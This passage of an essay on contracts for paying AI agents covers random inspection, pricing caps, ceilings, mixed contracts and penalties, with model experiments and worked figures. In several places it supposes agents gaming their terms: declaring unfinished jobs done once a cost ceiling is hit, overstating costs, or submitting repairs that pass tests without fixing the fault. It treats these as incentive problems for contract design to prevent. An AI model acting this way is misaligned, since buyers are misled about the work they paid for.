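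A computer can find the best contract efficiently if there are few models or few possible evaluation results. It can also do so if the two evaluations are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. But in general, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard.

The cost of inspection can use up the whole benefit. Suppose a good result is worth $2 to the buyer, costs the seller $1 to produce, and costs the buyer another $1 to verify. A buyer who checks every time gains nothing. In theory, the buyer could check one job in ten, pay $10 for each good result it confirms, and pay nothing for the other jobs. The seller would still receive $1 on average, and the buyer would gain 90 cents. Checking one job in a hundred and paying $100 would raise the buyer's gain to 99 cents.

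Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical because the seller would usually work for nothing. They also analyse contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment. Random checks sometimes save money under that restriction, but would not help the buyer in this example.

In a test on recorded answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the rough measure was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the closer inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. If an answer better than the reference was worth $2, the buyer did best by paying 3 cents for each long answer without inspection, inspecting only the short answers, and paying 47 cents for each short answer that beat the reference. This policy gave the provider a reason to use GPT-4o and left the buyer with $1.00 on average, 14% more than the best contract without the closer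 inspection.

A second experiment used results from six OpenAI models on software repairs, with two initial tests and eight further ones. When testing was cheap, the best policy was to run the further tests only if both initial tests passed. As the cost rose, it became better to run them only if both failed, and eventually not to run them at all. Saig and colleagues calculated these contracts from benchmark data and did not try them with a real provider.

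Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen use the first of these tests to argue for wider payment by results. They assume that an agent will act as if it were maximising money, partly because its provider does. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in Claude Code's performance after Anthropic let the model decide how long to think and lowered the default effort. They say these changes raised Anthropic's profit. But the changes would have saved money whatever the reason for them, so the savings don't show that profit was the motive. In the experiments described earlier, promised rewards barely changed models' work, which makes the assumption more plausible for companies than for the models themselves.

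Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also expect payment for computing to remain common if providers compete mainly on performance. In a market with a few dominant providers, only large buyers might be able to negotiate payment by result.

### Caps, ceilings and mixed contracts

Token use varies widely between runs, so a seller that promises a price in advance risks losing money. Fin initially charged $0.99 per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan. It later became profitable, but a smaller company might not survive such losses.

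Suppose 40% of jobs cost $1 to run, 40% cost $2 and 20% cost $8, and nobody can tell them apart beforehand. Every job succeeds if the agent finishes it, and the seller sets prices to break even.

| Terms | $1 job | $2 job | $8 job | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage, no limit | $1.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $2.80 |
| Usage, agent stops at $4 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.00, unfinished | $2.00 |
| Usage, seller finishes at its own expense above $4 | $1.67 | $3.33 | $4.00 | $2.80 |
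| Fixed price | $2.80 | $2.80 | $2.80 | $2.80 |

A hard cap that stops the agent protects the buyer from an $8 bill, but 40% of the buyer's spending goes to jobs that the agent never finishes. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report similar complaints from users who reach their usage limits partway through a response. They describe a method for limited budgets in which a language model estimates how much each part of a project would benefit from more spending, and an ordinary algorithm divides the money. This preserved more quality than letting the model divide the money itself, especially when the budget was tight.

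Caps suit customer service better, because a limit can stop new conversations without cutting off one in progress. HubSpot's agent stops taking new conversations when the buyer's credits run out. According to Díaz, Zendesk by default keeps working and charges for the excess, so a buyer who wants a firm limit has to change the setting.

A quote with a ceiling avoids unfinished work, but the seller has to charge two-thirds more for the easier jobs to cover losses on the harder ones. Once a job reaches the ceiling, the seller pays for every further step, so it has a reason to declare the job finished.

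Large sellers can offer such guarantees more cheaply because much of the variation in cost averages out over many jobs. The average cost would typically differ from $2.80 by about 21% over 20 of these jobs, but by only about 1% over 10,000 independent jobs. The seller would still face risks that affect many jobs at once, such as a caching bug or buyers who choose a fixed price only for their hardest work.

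In a mixed contract, the buyer pays part of the running cost and a bonus for success. If the buyer in the earlier example refunds half the cost of each run, a bonus of $3.33 is enough to make the thorough run worthwhile for the seller, and the buyer's average payment falls from $6 to $4.50. The buyer would then want the thorough run whenever success was worth at least $11.67, instead of $16.67. The seller still pays half the cost of any padding. But it can now profit by overstating its costs, so the buyer again needs a usage record that someone can check.

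Penalties for failure can lower the buyer's average payment without a token meter. If the seller receives $3.67 for a success and pays the buyer $3 for a failure, the buyer pays $3 on average, and the seller breaks even with either run. A slightly larger gap between the two amounts would make the thorough run more profitable. But few sellers may accept a penalty as large as the cost of the work, especially if the buyer decides what counts as failure.

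For software repairs, the buyer and seller could agree on tests that the agent cannot see or change, and the buyer could hold back part of the payment until the repair has worked for a month. This would give the seller a reason to avoid patches that pass the tests without fixing the fault. The seller would probably charge more for the delay, and the contract would have to specify who pays if a later change by the buyer breaks the repair.
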